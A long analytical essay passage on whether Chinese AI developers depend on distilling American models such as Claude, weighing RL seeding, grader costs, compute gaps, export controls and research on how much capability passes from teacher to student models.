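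*Interconnected*, a separate newsletter with a similar name, explains distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of data. Its author visited most of China's leading AI companies in 2026 and found no full-fledged industry selling expert-made data there. One team had tried Chinese vendors and found them a waste of time and money. *Interconnected* considers building such an industry much easier than building advanced chipmaking machines, because selling data takes little capital or technology and new firms will appear once there is demand.

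Chinese developers may already be turning to other sources of data. In April, Lambert and Brand were struck by how little outside data these developers seemed to use, but by July they were hearing of new data companies in China and of developers wanting to buy from them. Brand cautions that their hosts may not have told them everything, and secondhand reports of new companies are weak evidence that these companies can replace Claude as a source of training data.

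Distillation also saves compute, and Interconnects adds that getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A follower that lost this access would have to generate the replacement text on its own chips, and it already has too few. Even if it knew how to do without distillation, the switch could take a lot of compute.

Interconnected also argues that start-ups need distillation more than large technology companies do. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun have few data sources of their own. Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent can train their models on data from their other businesses, much as Google can use YouTube. This difference seemed to explain why Anthropic's first accusations, in February, named only start-ups.

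The later accusations don't fit so well. Anthropic's September report attributes by far the largest campaign to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi. Interconnected had allowed that large companies might distil without needing to, and Alibaba can afford to do so for a modest benefit. But Alibaba was allegedly seeking reasoning traces for agentic work and software, which records of what people buy or watch can't replace. ByteDance and Tencent don't appear in Anthropic's counts, so the distinction may hold for them. On the present evidence, having a large parent company is a poor guide to whether a developer distils, and nobody has shown how much having one reduces the need to distil.

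Interconnected expects "a temporary setback for some labs" if American companies shut off distillation, with the start-ups suffering most, but it doesn't estimate how long the setback would last. It also suggests that tolerating some distillation might help to keep a competitor behind, on the grounds that a student can never be more capable than its teacher. Claude Sonnet is a counterexample, because it was ahead of Claude Opus for a time.

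### How much a small seed can matter

A distilled data set can be tiny compared with the rest of training and still determine whether RL gets started.

Take a task that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts, and suppose SFT on a teacher's transcripts raises this to once in 20. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. When every attempt in the group fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing. The LessWrong post *do your capabilities homework* quotes a set-up with groups of eight attempts of 16,000 tokens each, which gives these figures:

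| | Before seeding | After seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Groups with at least one success | 0.08% | 34% |
| Tokens generated per success | 160 million | 320,000 |

The seed's share of the training data, and even the improvement right after SFT, badly understate the value of this 500-fold saving.

But the developer could also make the seed itself, by running the unseeded model until it had 1,000 successes and fine-tuning it on those. That would take about 10 million attempts. Lambert recalls that Thinking Machines used something like 20 to 40 million in a final RL run, so the search would add a quarter to a half as many again. A rich developer might do that for one important skill, though hardly for a hundred. Starting with easier versions of the task, on which the model succeeds more often, and working up would take fewer attempts. DeepSeek says it got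 reasoning started without a teacher's traces in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Microsoft says the same of MAI-Thinking-1.

The advantage also shrinks as training goes on. Once the unseeded model reaches one success in 20 by itself, RL can proceed much as it would have after seeding. In that case, the teacher has saved the follower time and compute, perhaps a lot of both, but has not raised the level the follower could eventually reach.

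For mathematics and code, Lambert and Brand think the harder problem is finding tasks that are difficult for current models, run in a realistic software environment and can't be passed by cheating. A rival's transcripts don't supply such tasks, but its model might help to make them, as Claude allegedly did for Zhipu and Xiaomi. RL on those tasks would depend partly on the rival's model, which makes it harder to separate independent RL from the distilled seed.

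### Whether a rival's model can guide RL

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks distillation is now part of RL. His *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* appeared on 20 July 2026, a few days after the release of Kimi K3. According to Lambert and Brand, he argues that distillation matters more as RL grows, because Chinese companies can have the strongest American models grade their student models' attempts.

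The student still writes every attempt, so this training is on-policy and Lambert's objection to off-policy text doesn't apply. He instead answers Thompson by saying that grading tens of millions of attempts with Fable or GPT-5.6 would be "insanely expensive" and probably too slow, and that the follower might do just as well with its own grader.

The expense may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. Thompson says OpenAI's Sol costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, grading a 16,000-token attempt with a 500-token verdict would cost about 10 cents, so grading 20 to 40 million attempts would cost $2–4 million. If the attempts were agentic tasks of 200,000 tokens each, the bill would be $20–40 million, which is a lot for a start-up but probably not for Alibaba.

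The volume also isn't obviously out of reach. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that pace 40 million grades would take about two weeks. Speed and reliability are bigger problems. RL needs grades promptly, or expensive chips sit idle, and Brand says the grader should ideally run on the same chips as the student or close to them. A follower that relies on thousands of accounts, any of which might disappear, would struggle to get grades that quickly and reliably. Interconnects said in February that this made it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude for live grading.

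Lambert also calls model graders messy, and he cites research in his lecture showing that they are inconsistent and favour their own writing. But in the same lecture he says frontier models are already so well trained for judging that developers rarely need a specialised judge. This somewhat weakens his suggestion that a follower's own grader would be as good.

A follower could avoid most of these difficulties by distilling the grader. It would collect some of Claude's grades, train its own model to imitate them and use that model for the millions of judgements in RL. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* describes a similar method, in which companies collect ranked responses from a rival's model as preference data for RL. Lambert suspects that DeepSeek used its few graded samples to initialise an internal model or run a small experiment. He takes the small number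 as a sign that the effect was small, but a grader trained on 100,000 judgements can then make 40 million. How much this helps depends on how good the copied grader is, and neither Lambert nor Thompson has evidence on that.

Their disagreement doesn't extend to policy. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Thompson's proposal for a law against terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for US companies. Lambert sympathises, but fears that people who want restrictions will use Thompson's account of RL to justify them.

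### Skills the follower has yet to develop

Lambert grants that distillation can bring large gains in skills for which a developer doesn't yet have a full training pipeline. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A follower could collect some physics problems, get a frontier model's solutions and use them for a first round of supervised fine-tuning. In the podcast, he estimates the benefit at a few months in a specific domain.

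A delay of a few months matters because the leaders keep finding new domains. Lambert himself describes a pattern in which OpenAI or Anthropic becomes very good at some niche and Chinese companies then use samples from its model to start their own data production. If that continues, a follower without access would lose a few months each time. The delay in any one skill, such as physics, could still be the "temporary setback" that Interconnected describes. But the follower would always be late to the newest skills, so its extra delay overall could be permanent.

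Followers also differ in what they could use in place of a teacher model. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. A developer that does without a rival's outputs needs compute to find its own first successes, generate its own data and run its own graders.

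## The view that computing power decides who reaches the frontier

Many followers have little compute to spare for that work. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). Epoch AI concludes that a developer with so much less compute probably can't make up the difference by using it better, although distillation would help more than anything else. Also in April 2026, Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers could follow so closely, and called the best chips a major advantage for American companies.

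### Three ways to make up for less compute

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Any of these can help it train a better model with the same chips, but it catches up only if it benefits more than the leaders do.

effective gap = (leader's compute × leader's efficiency) / (follower's compute × follower's efficiency)

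Efficiency here means how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute. Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and the two start out equally efficient. If both triple their efficiency, the leader's advantage is still tenfold. If the follower triples its efficiency and the leader improves only 1.5-fold, the advantage falls to fivefold.

Epoch AI expects leaders to invent faster than followers, if anything, though there is a reasonable case for the opposite. Scarcity forces followers to be thrifty, and a failed gamble on an unusual design costs them less than it would cost a company whose training runs are many times larger. DeepSeek developed GRPO under such conditions. But testing ideas takes compute, which leaders have more of, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, save more the larger the training run.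 Leaders can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Google, which produced the Transformer, and OpenAI, which produced the first reasoning models, are both rich in compute. And when DeepSeek publishes a good method, OpenAI can use it too.

Copying has the same weakness, because the leader can copy its followers' methods too. It also takes time, since even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving. Epoch AI accepts that copying can be quick, as it was with reasoning models, but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

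Distillation favours the follower much more clearly, since the leader has no better models than its own to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Small student models lose some of their teachers' breadth, and the ones that look best on benchmarks may do worse on other tasks. The student still needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.

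### What remains of a tenfold gap

The best statistical support for putting compute first comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

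ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. A model that scored 50% would be expected to score 69% with ten times the compute. The period effect measures improvements that the whole field shares, which were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024. The developer effect measures what one company does better than others.

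The data end before reinforcement learning took up much of the leaders' compute, and a single test can't measure general capability. Mertens and colleagues also count teacher models as part of the developer effect, along with good data and skilled engineering, so their result can't isolate distillation. It does suggest that these factors together mattered less than scale at the frontier, though they mattered far more for smaller models.

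These figures give a rough estimate of how many months a gap in compute puts a follower behind. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although data on closed models are thin after early 2025. Shared methods add about another threefold a year. A leader's effective compute therefore grows about twelvefold a year, and a follower with 1/g of the leader's effective compute lags by ln(g) / ln(12) years. This assumes that both sides get the shared improvements at the same time.

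| Saving from distillation | Gap left | Lag | Gap after the leaders double their compute | Lag then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 11 months | 20 | 14 months |
| threefold | 3.3 | 6 months | 6.7 | 9 months |
| fivefold | 2 | 3 months | 4 | 7 months |

The lag for a threefold saving is close to the seven-month average for Chinese models, though Epoch AI has recorded gaps of four to fourteen months. This match is weak evidence, because the real compute gap may not be tenfold and the saving could come from good engineering as much as from distillation.

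Comparing the rows is more useful. Losing a threefold saving from distillation adds five months to a follower's lag and losing a fivefold saving adds eight, while a doubling of the leaders' compute adds only about three. So even if compute matters most overall, cutting off distillation could set a follower back further than one doubling of the leaders' compute. But the leaders can double their compute again after a follower has already lost the whole saving.

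### How large the American lead in compute is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI had 17 times as much computing power as two years earlier, and it has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

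China as a whole had little more computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through 2025, about a third of its total. That implies a total of around 2 million, shared by all its developers and every other user of AI chips. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for the smuggled chips alone, and Epoch AI leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

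For the start-ups, the gap is more than tenfold. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, so OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

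Most of this money pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. The final training runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Comparing only the final runs therefore leaves out most of the cost of staying at the frontier.

It is also compatible with followers saving a lot. If they skip failed experiments by learning from the leaders, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax, which allegedly distilled Claude, fits that prediction, but its share falls to about 12% if its video models are left out. Z.ai doesn't fit it. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. At least in these accounts, no follower has avoided doing most of its own experiments by copying or distilling.

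### Chinese chips and export controls

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines needed to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

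Huawei's chips lag further behind Nvidia's in training models than in generating text. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that matching one of Nvidia's best chips takes eight to ten Huawei chips when training a frontier model, but only three to five when generating text. Pretraining a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and five days on the same number of Nvidia's. RL and producing synthetic data consist mostly of generation, so Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's in the work that a follower would have to take on if it lost access to a rival's outputs. But Huawei's chips are scarce. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 of them, which he considered equal to 4,000 from Nvidia.

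Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres outside China. The US Commerce Department moved to close that route in November 2026 with a rule that also tightened licensing for five countries from which chips often reach China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how US policy could change the ratio of all compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement, together with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would double the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it would be between 5 and 17, depending on how fast China expands its own production. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 or 3 by 2030.

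Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth over the coming year. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst who blames US chip controls. In the longer run, the controls may also help Huawei. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the controls give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips.

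The new rule will make distillation's contribution harder to measure. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers are losing access to chips and to American models' outputs at the same time. If they fall further behind, both sides of the argument will be able to cite that as evidence for their view.

### Leaders that use their own models for research

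Epoch AI's essay says the gap could widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, because leading companies can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. In April, Epoch AI thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing.

Better evidence now comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis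 includes other companies' models.

Even if the leader's pace rose only to 1.4 times the old one, a follower that kept to the old pace would fall behind by about five months' worth of progress every year. If the leader's pace doubled, the follower would fall behind by a full year's worth. Distillation gives a one-off saving, so it couldn't offset a loss that recurs every year.

Training on Claude's outputs wouldn't reproduce this advantage, because it wouldn't give another developer the results of Anthropic's experiments or the chips used to run them. Those results are valuable enough that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the information could speed up other developers.

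Followers can get part of this advantage, however. A follower can pay for Claude and use it for its own research, as Alibaba allegedly did, or do the same with a student model it has distilled. But it can't get the leader's unreleased model this way, or the compute to test as many of the model's ideas. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why American models are ahead again"), expects this to change the contest. Better American models used to mean better teachers for Chinese developers, but Qi argues that American companies are now releasing less capability and using more of it internally.

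How far this goes is uncertain. Denain told Lambert (2026) in a September interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not very strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. METR's later assessment is stronger evidence that research has sped up, but it too mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

### Models that did worse with more compute, or well with less

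Having more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and 4, and probably ByteDance's Doubao Pro, were inefficient for their size. Meta's AI laboratory had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was still trying to catch up. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet the two have traded places at the top of the ECI. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th, so a company can evidently waste a tenfold advantage in compute.

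That refutes the idea that the developer with the most chips always wins. But Epoch AI claims only that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute will rarely reach the frontier, and Grok's inefficiency isn't evidence against that. Compute seems to determine which companies can compete for the lead, but it doesn't determine how they rank.

DeepSeek-R1 is harder for this view to explain. Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times its figure for R1 and exactly the gap that it considers too large to overcome. Yet R1 finished only three ECI points behind. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training gave an exceptionally large saving in compute, that OpenAI found it first and that every company was then scrambling to work it out. The comparison also covers only final training, and the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added relatively little. If DeepSeek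 did train on o1's outputs, copying and distillation together nearly closed the gap. Either way, R1 shows that a tenfold disadvantage can almost vanish when a powerful new method appears, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out this happening again.

Kimi K3 raises the same problem. Cunningham estimates that its pretraining used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, barely more than GPT-4's did over three years earlier. If frontier training runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, they would have been about 100 times larger than GPT-4's by the time K3 came out. That extrapolation is fragile, and Cunningham had to guess how much text Moonshot used. But Moonshot may well have reached third place on Artificial Analysis's index with less than a tenth of the training compute used at the frontier. Its position has since looked weaker. Qi reports that after Artificial Analysis adopted harder and less public tests in October,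 the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

The followers look even more impressive relative to their funding. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, although private AI investment was 23 times higher in the United States. But private investment pays for much besides training frontier models, so it is a poor proxy for compute.

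### What this implies about the need to distil

If compute decides who reaches the frontier, a developer with enough of it can get there without distilling a rival's model. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for a single skill far more than for general capability. A developer with a tenth of the compute could therefore use distillation to catch up in mathematics, for example, without matching the leading model overall.

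How much distillation matters to a developer with a fixed amount of compute depends on how far that amount falls short of the leaders'. A developer with half the leaders' compute might catch up through good engineering alone, while one with a thirtieth, like MiniMax, would still be six times short after a fivefold saving. Distillation could decide whether a developer reaches the frontier only between these extremes, perhaps at a third to a fifth of the leaders' compute.

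On this view, followers need distillation to avoid falling further behind, if Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is right. Without it, they would fall about five to eight months further behind. The gap would then stay constant as long as the ratio of leaders' to followers' compute didn't change and the leaders' models didn't speed up research more than the followers' models did.

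## How much capability passes from teacher to student

Whether distillation saves a follower several times its compute depends on how much a student can learn from a teacher's text. The best-known early experiment, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), suggested that it learns very little. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers to test whether such models had nearly caught up with it, as many people then believed.

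"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) fine-tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

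The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. The base model answered with a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and in 81% after training. It also took on ChatGPT's confident tone, which misled raters who didn't check the facts. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much data can't add much to it. They conclude that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

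Narrow imitation worked much better. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same model's score from 20 to 27. That closed almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT on this one test.

These copies learned from ordinary chat answers. Students have since learned far more from reasoning traces.

### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek released R1 along with several small models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that DeepSeek collected 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About 600,000 of these were worked solutions to reasoning problems, left after DeepSeek had discarded the incorrect ones. DeepSeek then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on this text in two or three passes, without RL.

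The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in one attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, is there for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
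|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. On GPQA, however, it scored far below GPT-4o and not much above the 25% expected from random guessing. This fits the 2023 result. A student can learn from a few billion tokens how to work through a problem, but it can't learn all the science that a much larger model learned in pretraining. DeepSeek may have widened the contrast between the maths and science scores by building the two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

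The 32-billion-weight student came close to its teacher, R1, but running it takes nearly as much compute per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. The smaller students are a harder test of compression, and they lost a lot of R1's capability.

According to the paper, DeepSeek trained these students only by fine-tuning them on text, although Epoch AI describes them as having matched R1's probabilities. An outsider who managed to see a closed model's reasoning traces could therefore do the same.

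### Distillation against RL on the same base

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-weight model could have done as well by itself. It trained the same base model with RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 attempts a step, that is over five million attempts.

| Training of the 32-billion-weight base | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
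|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, with the widest margins on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. This is the closest public comparison to a clean test of training one model with and without a teacher, but it didn't hold compute fixed. The student benefited from a teacher that DeepSeek had already post-trained for 142,000 chip-hours, and writing the examples took only 5,000 more.

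The result is strong evidence that distillation is the cheaper way to make a good small model, but weaker evidence about developers that are behind the leader but have a very large model of their own. DeepSeek found that the success of RL from scratch depended heavily on the size of the base model. Its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights gave no meaningful improvement on AIME, whereas R1-Zero, built on the 671-billion-weight base, reached 77.9% by RL alone. A developer near the frontier has a base model closer in size to the larger one. DeepSeek also concludes that going further may still take stronger base models and more RL.

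Distillation and RL also work well together. For example, other researchers made the model AceReason by running RL on R1's 7-billion-weight student. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that AceReason solved 71% of the AIME 2024 problems in its tests, compared with 51% for the original student.

### A law for distillation

The experiments so far each compare a few models. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, looked for a general rule. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They trained the students to match the teachers' full probabilities at every token, as in Hinton's original method.

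They measured performance by loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%, and lower is better. For a student with N weights trained on D tokens, their law is

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · (1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ the teacher's. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants that the team fitted to its experiments, and the resulting law predicts losses to within about 1%.

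The long product after the plus sign measures how badly the student imitates its teacher. Its last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The middle factor depends on how good the teacher is relative to the student. It is close to 0 for a weak teacher, which the student can imitate almost perfectly, and approaches 1 for a strong teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through Lₜ.

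The law explains how a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, its loss, Lₜ, falls, but the imitation term grows because the teacher's probabilities become harder for the student to reproduce. If the teacher's loss falls from 2.3 to 2.1 while the imitation term rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the student's loss rises from 2.4 to 2.5. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in how much the two models can learn, which depends only partly on their sizes.

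The comparison with ordinary training depends on whether the developer's compute budget has to cover the teacher. Training a model on one token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it. If running the student on a token takes 1 unit of compute, training it on that token takes 3, and getting the probabilities from a teacher ten times its size takes 10. A developer whose budget has to cover both can therefore train the student on less than a quarter as many tokens as it could without a teacher.

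Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's compute or data is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher just to make one student, it does better to train the student directly. With enough compute or data, ordinary training always catches up with distillation.

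A follower that distils a rival's model meets the second condition, since the rival has paid for the teacher. The first condition is harder to judge, because frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments and train on far more text. The law also covers pretraining on the teacher's full output probabilities rather than on text it generates, and it predicts loss on web text, which isn't the same as skill in reasoning. Still, the law supports the idea that distillation saves compute without raising the level that a developer with enough compute and data could reach.

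### A stronger model is not always a better teacher

OpenThoughts, a project by Guha and colleagues to build open training data for reasoning, found the same pattern when students learned only from text. In more than 1,000 experiments, the team varied one step of the data preparation at a time, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 31,600 examples, and averaged its scores on eight tests. In one comparison, three teachers answered the same mathematics questions.

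| Teacher | Mathematics | Science | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 53.2 | 10.9 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 14.9 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0 | 38.2 | 7.1 | 30.6 |

A teacher's own scores are a poor guide to how well its students will do. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the best teacher even though R1 beats it by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam. But weaker models don't generally teach better, as Microsoft's Phi-4 shows. The way a teacher writes may also matter. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) notes that reasoning traces differ greatly in length and style, with OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models writing concise ones and R1 more detailed ones.

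Before this training, the student averaged about 46 in mathematics, 29 in science and 17 in code. Training on QwQ's mathematics data raised its science score by more than 20 points but lowered its code score. Some reasoning ability evidently carries over to other subjects, but a developer can't rely on this.

A large data set also made up for the weaker teacher. The final OpenThoughts data set had 1.2 million examples, with 16 answers from QwQ to each question, which implies only about 75,000 different questions. A 7-billion-weight student trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 38% for R1's student of the same size.

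Lambert says the developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. He concludes that the most advanced models may not be the ones that make distillation work. If so, a follower could lose access to the best American model and still have a good teacher. But QwQ and R1 were both far more capable than a 7-billion-weight student, whereas a follower that already matches the best open models has less to learn from them and may need a stronger teacher for the skills it lacks.

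The way researchers ran their tests may also account for some of the evidence for the capacity gap. To compare teachers fairly, earlier studies used only the problems that both teachers had solved. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out that this filter discards the stronger teacher's extra correct answers. In one case it cut the larger teacher's data from 1,928 examples to 1,684. When all the correct answers were kept, the stronger teacher produced students that were as good or better. OpenThoughts didn't filter its data in this way, so the filter doesn't explain why QwQ did better than R1.

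### Learning from several in-house teachers

When a developer trains one model on everything, progress in one skill can damage another, as happened with code in QwQ's student. DeepSeek and others now avoid this by training separate specialists and combining them through on-policy distillation.

The developer makes several copies of one model and uses RL to turn each into a specialist in a different area, such as mathematics, code or work with software tools. It then trains a single student on a mixture of problems from all these areas, and each specialist scores the student's attempts at problems in its own area. Since the specialists come from the same model as the student and are usually the same size, the capacity gap between them and the student should be small.

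A teacher can even be the student itself with some extra information. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a model answers each problem many times, and the researchers select a solution that reaches the most common answer. One copy of the model reads this solution and scores the attempts of another copy that hasn't seen it. This raised the average score from 66.0 to 76.5 without any human answer key, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions raised it only to 67.4. How much a student learns depends heavily on the method as well as the teacher, and the better method here can't be used through a closed API.

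In-house teachers also make a rival's contribution harder to trace. A developer might train its code specialist on Claude's transcripts, improve the specialist by RL and only then distil it into the final model. Lambert says multi-teacher distillation complicates working out how much the early fine-tuning helps the final model. The transcripts could have been vital to the specialist, or RL might have made it just as capable without them.

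### How students pass their teachers

A developer can train a student on only the teacher's correct solutions. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of hard problem once in 20 attempts. If the developer collects 16 attempts at each problem, it has a 56% chance of getting at least one correct solution. It can then discard the wrong attempts and give the student correct solutions to more than half of these problems, even though the teacher usually fails them.

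To train a student that outperforms its teacher, a developer needs some way of checking the teacher's answers. If there is no answer key, the developer can use the teacher's most common answer. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems in a single attempt, but 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. A student that learned to give the majority answer on its first attempt would therefore do better than R1 does in a single attempt.

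DeepSeek's training of R1 is a documented case of a student outperforming its teacher on some problems. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of the model attempt each problem several times, kept the correct solutions, and fine-tuned the original V3 base model on these and some other data. Before any RL of its own, this student solved 33.2% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 30.4% for the intermediate version. A final round of RL raised the student's score to 34.4%. The improvement from fine-tuning was modest, and the student was no better than its teacher on problems of medium difficulty.

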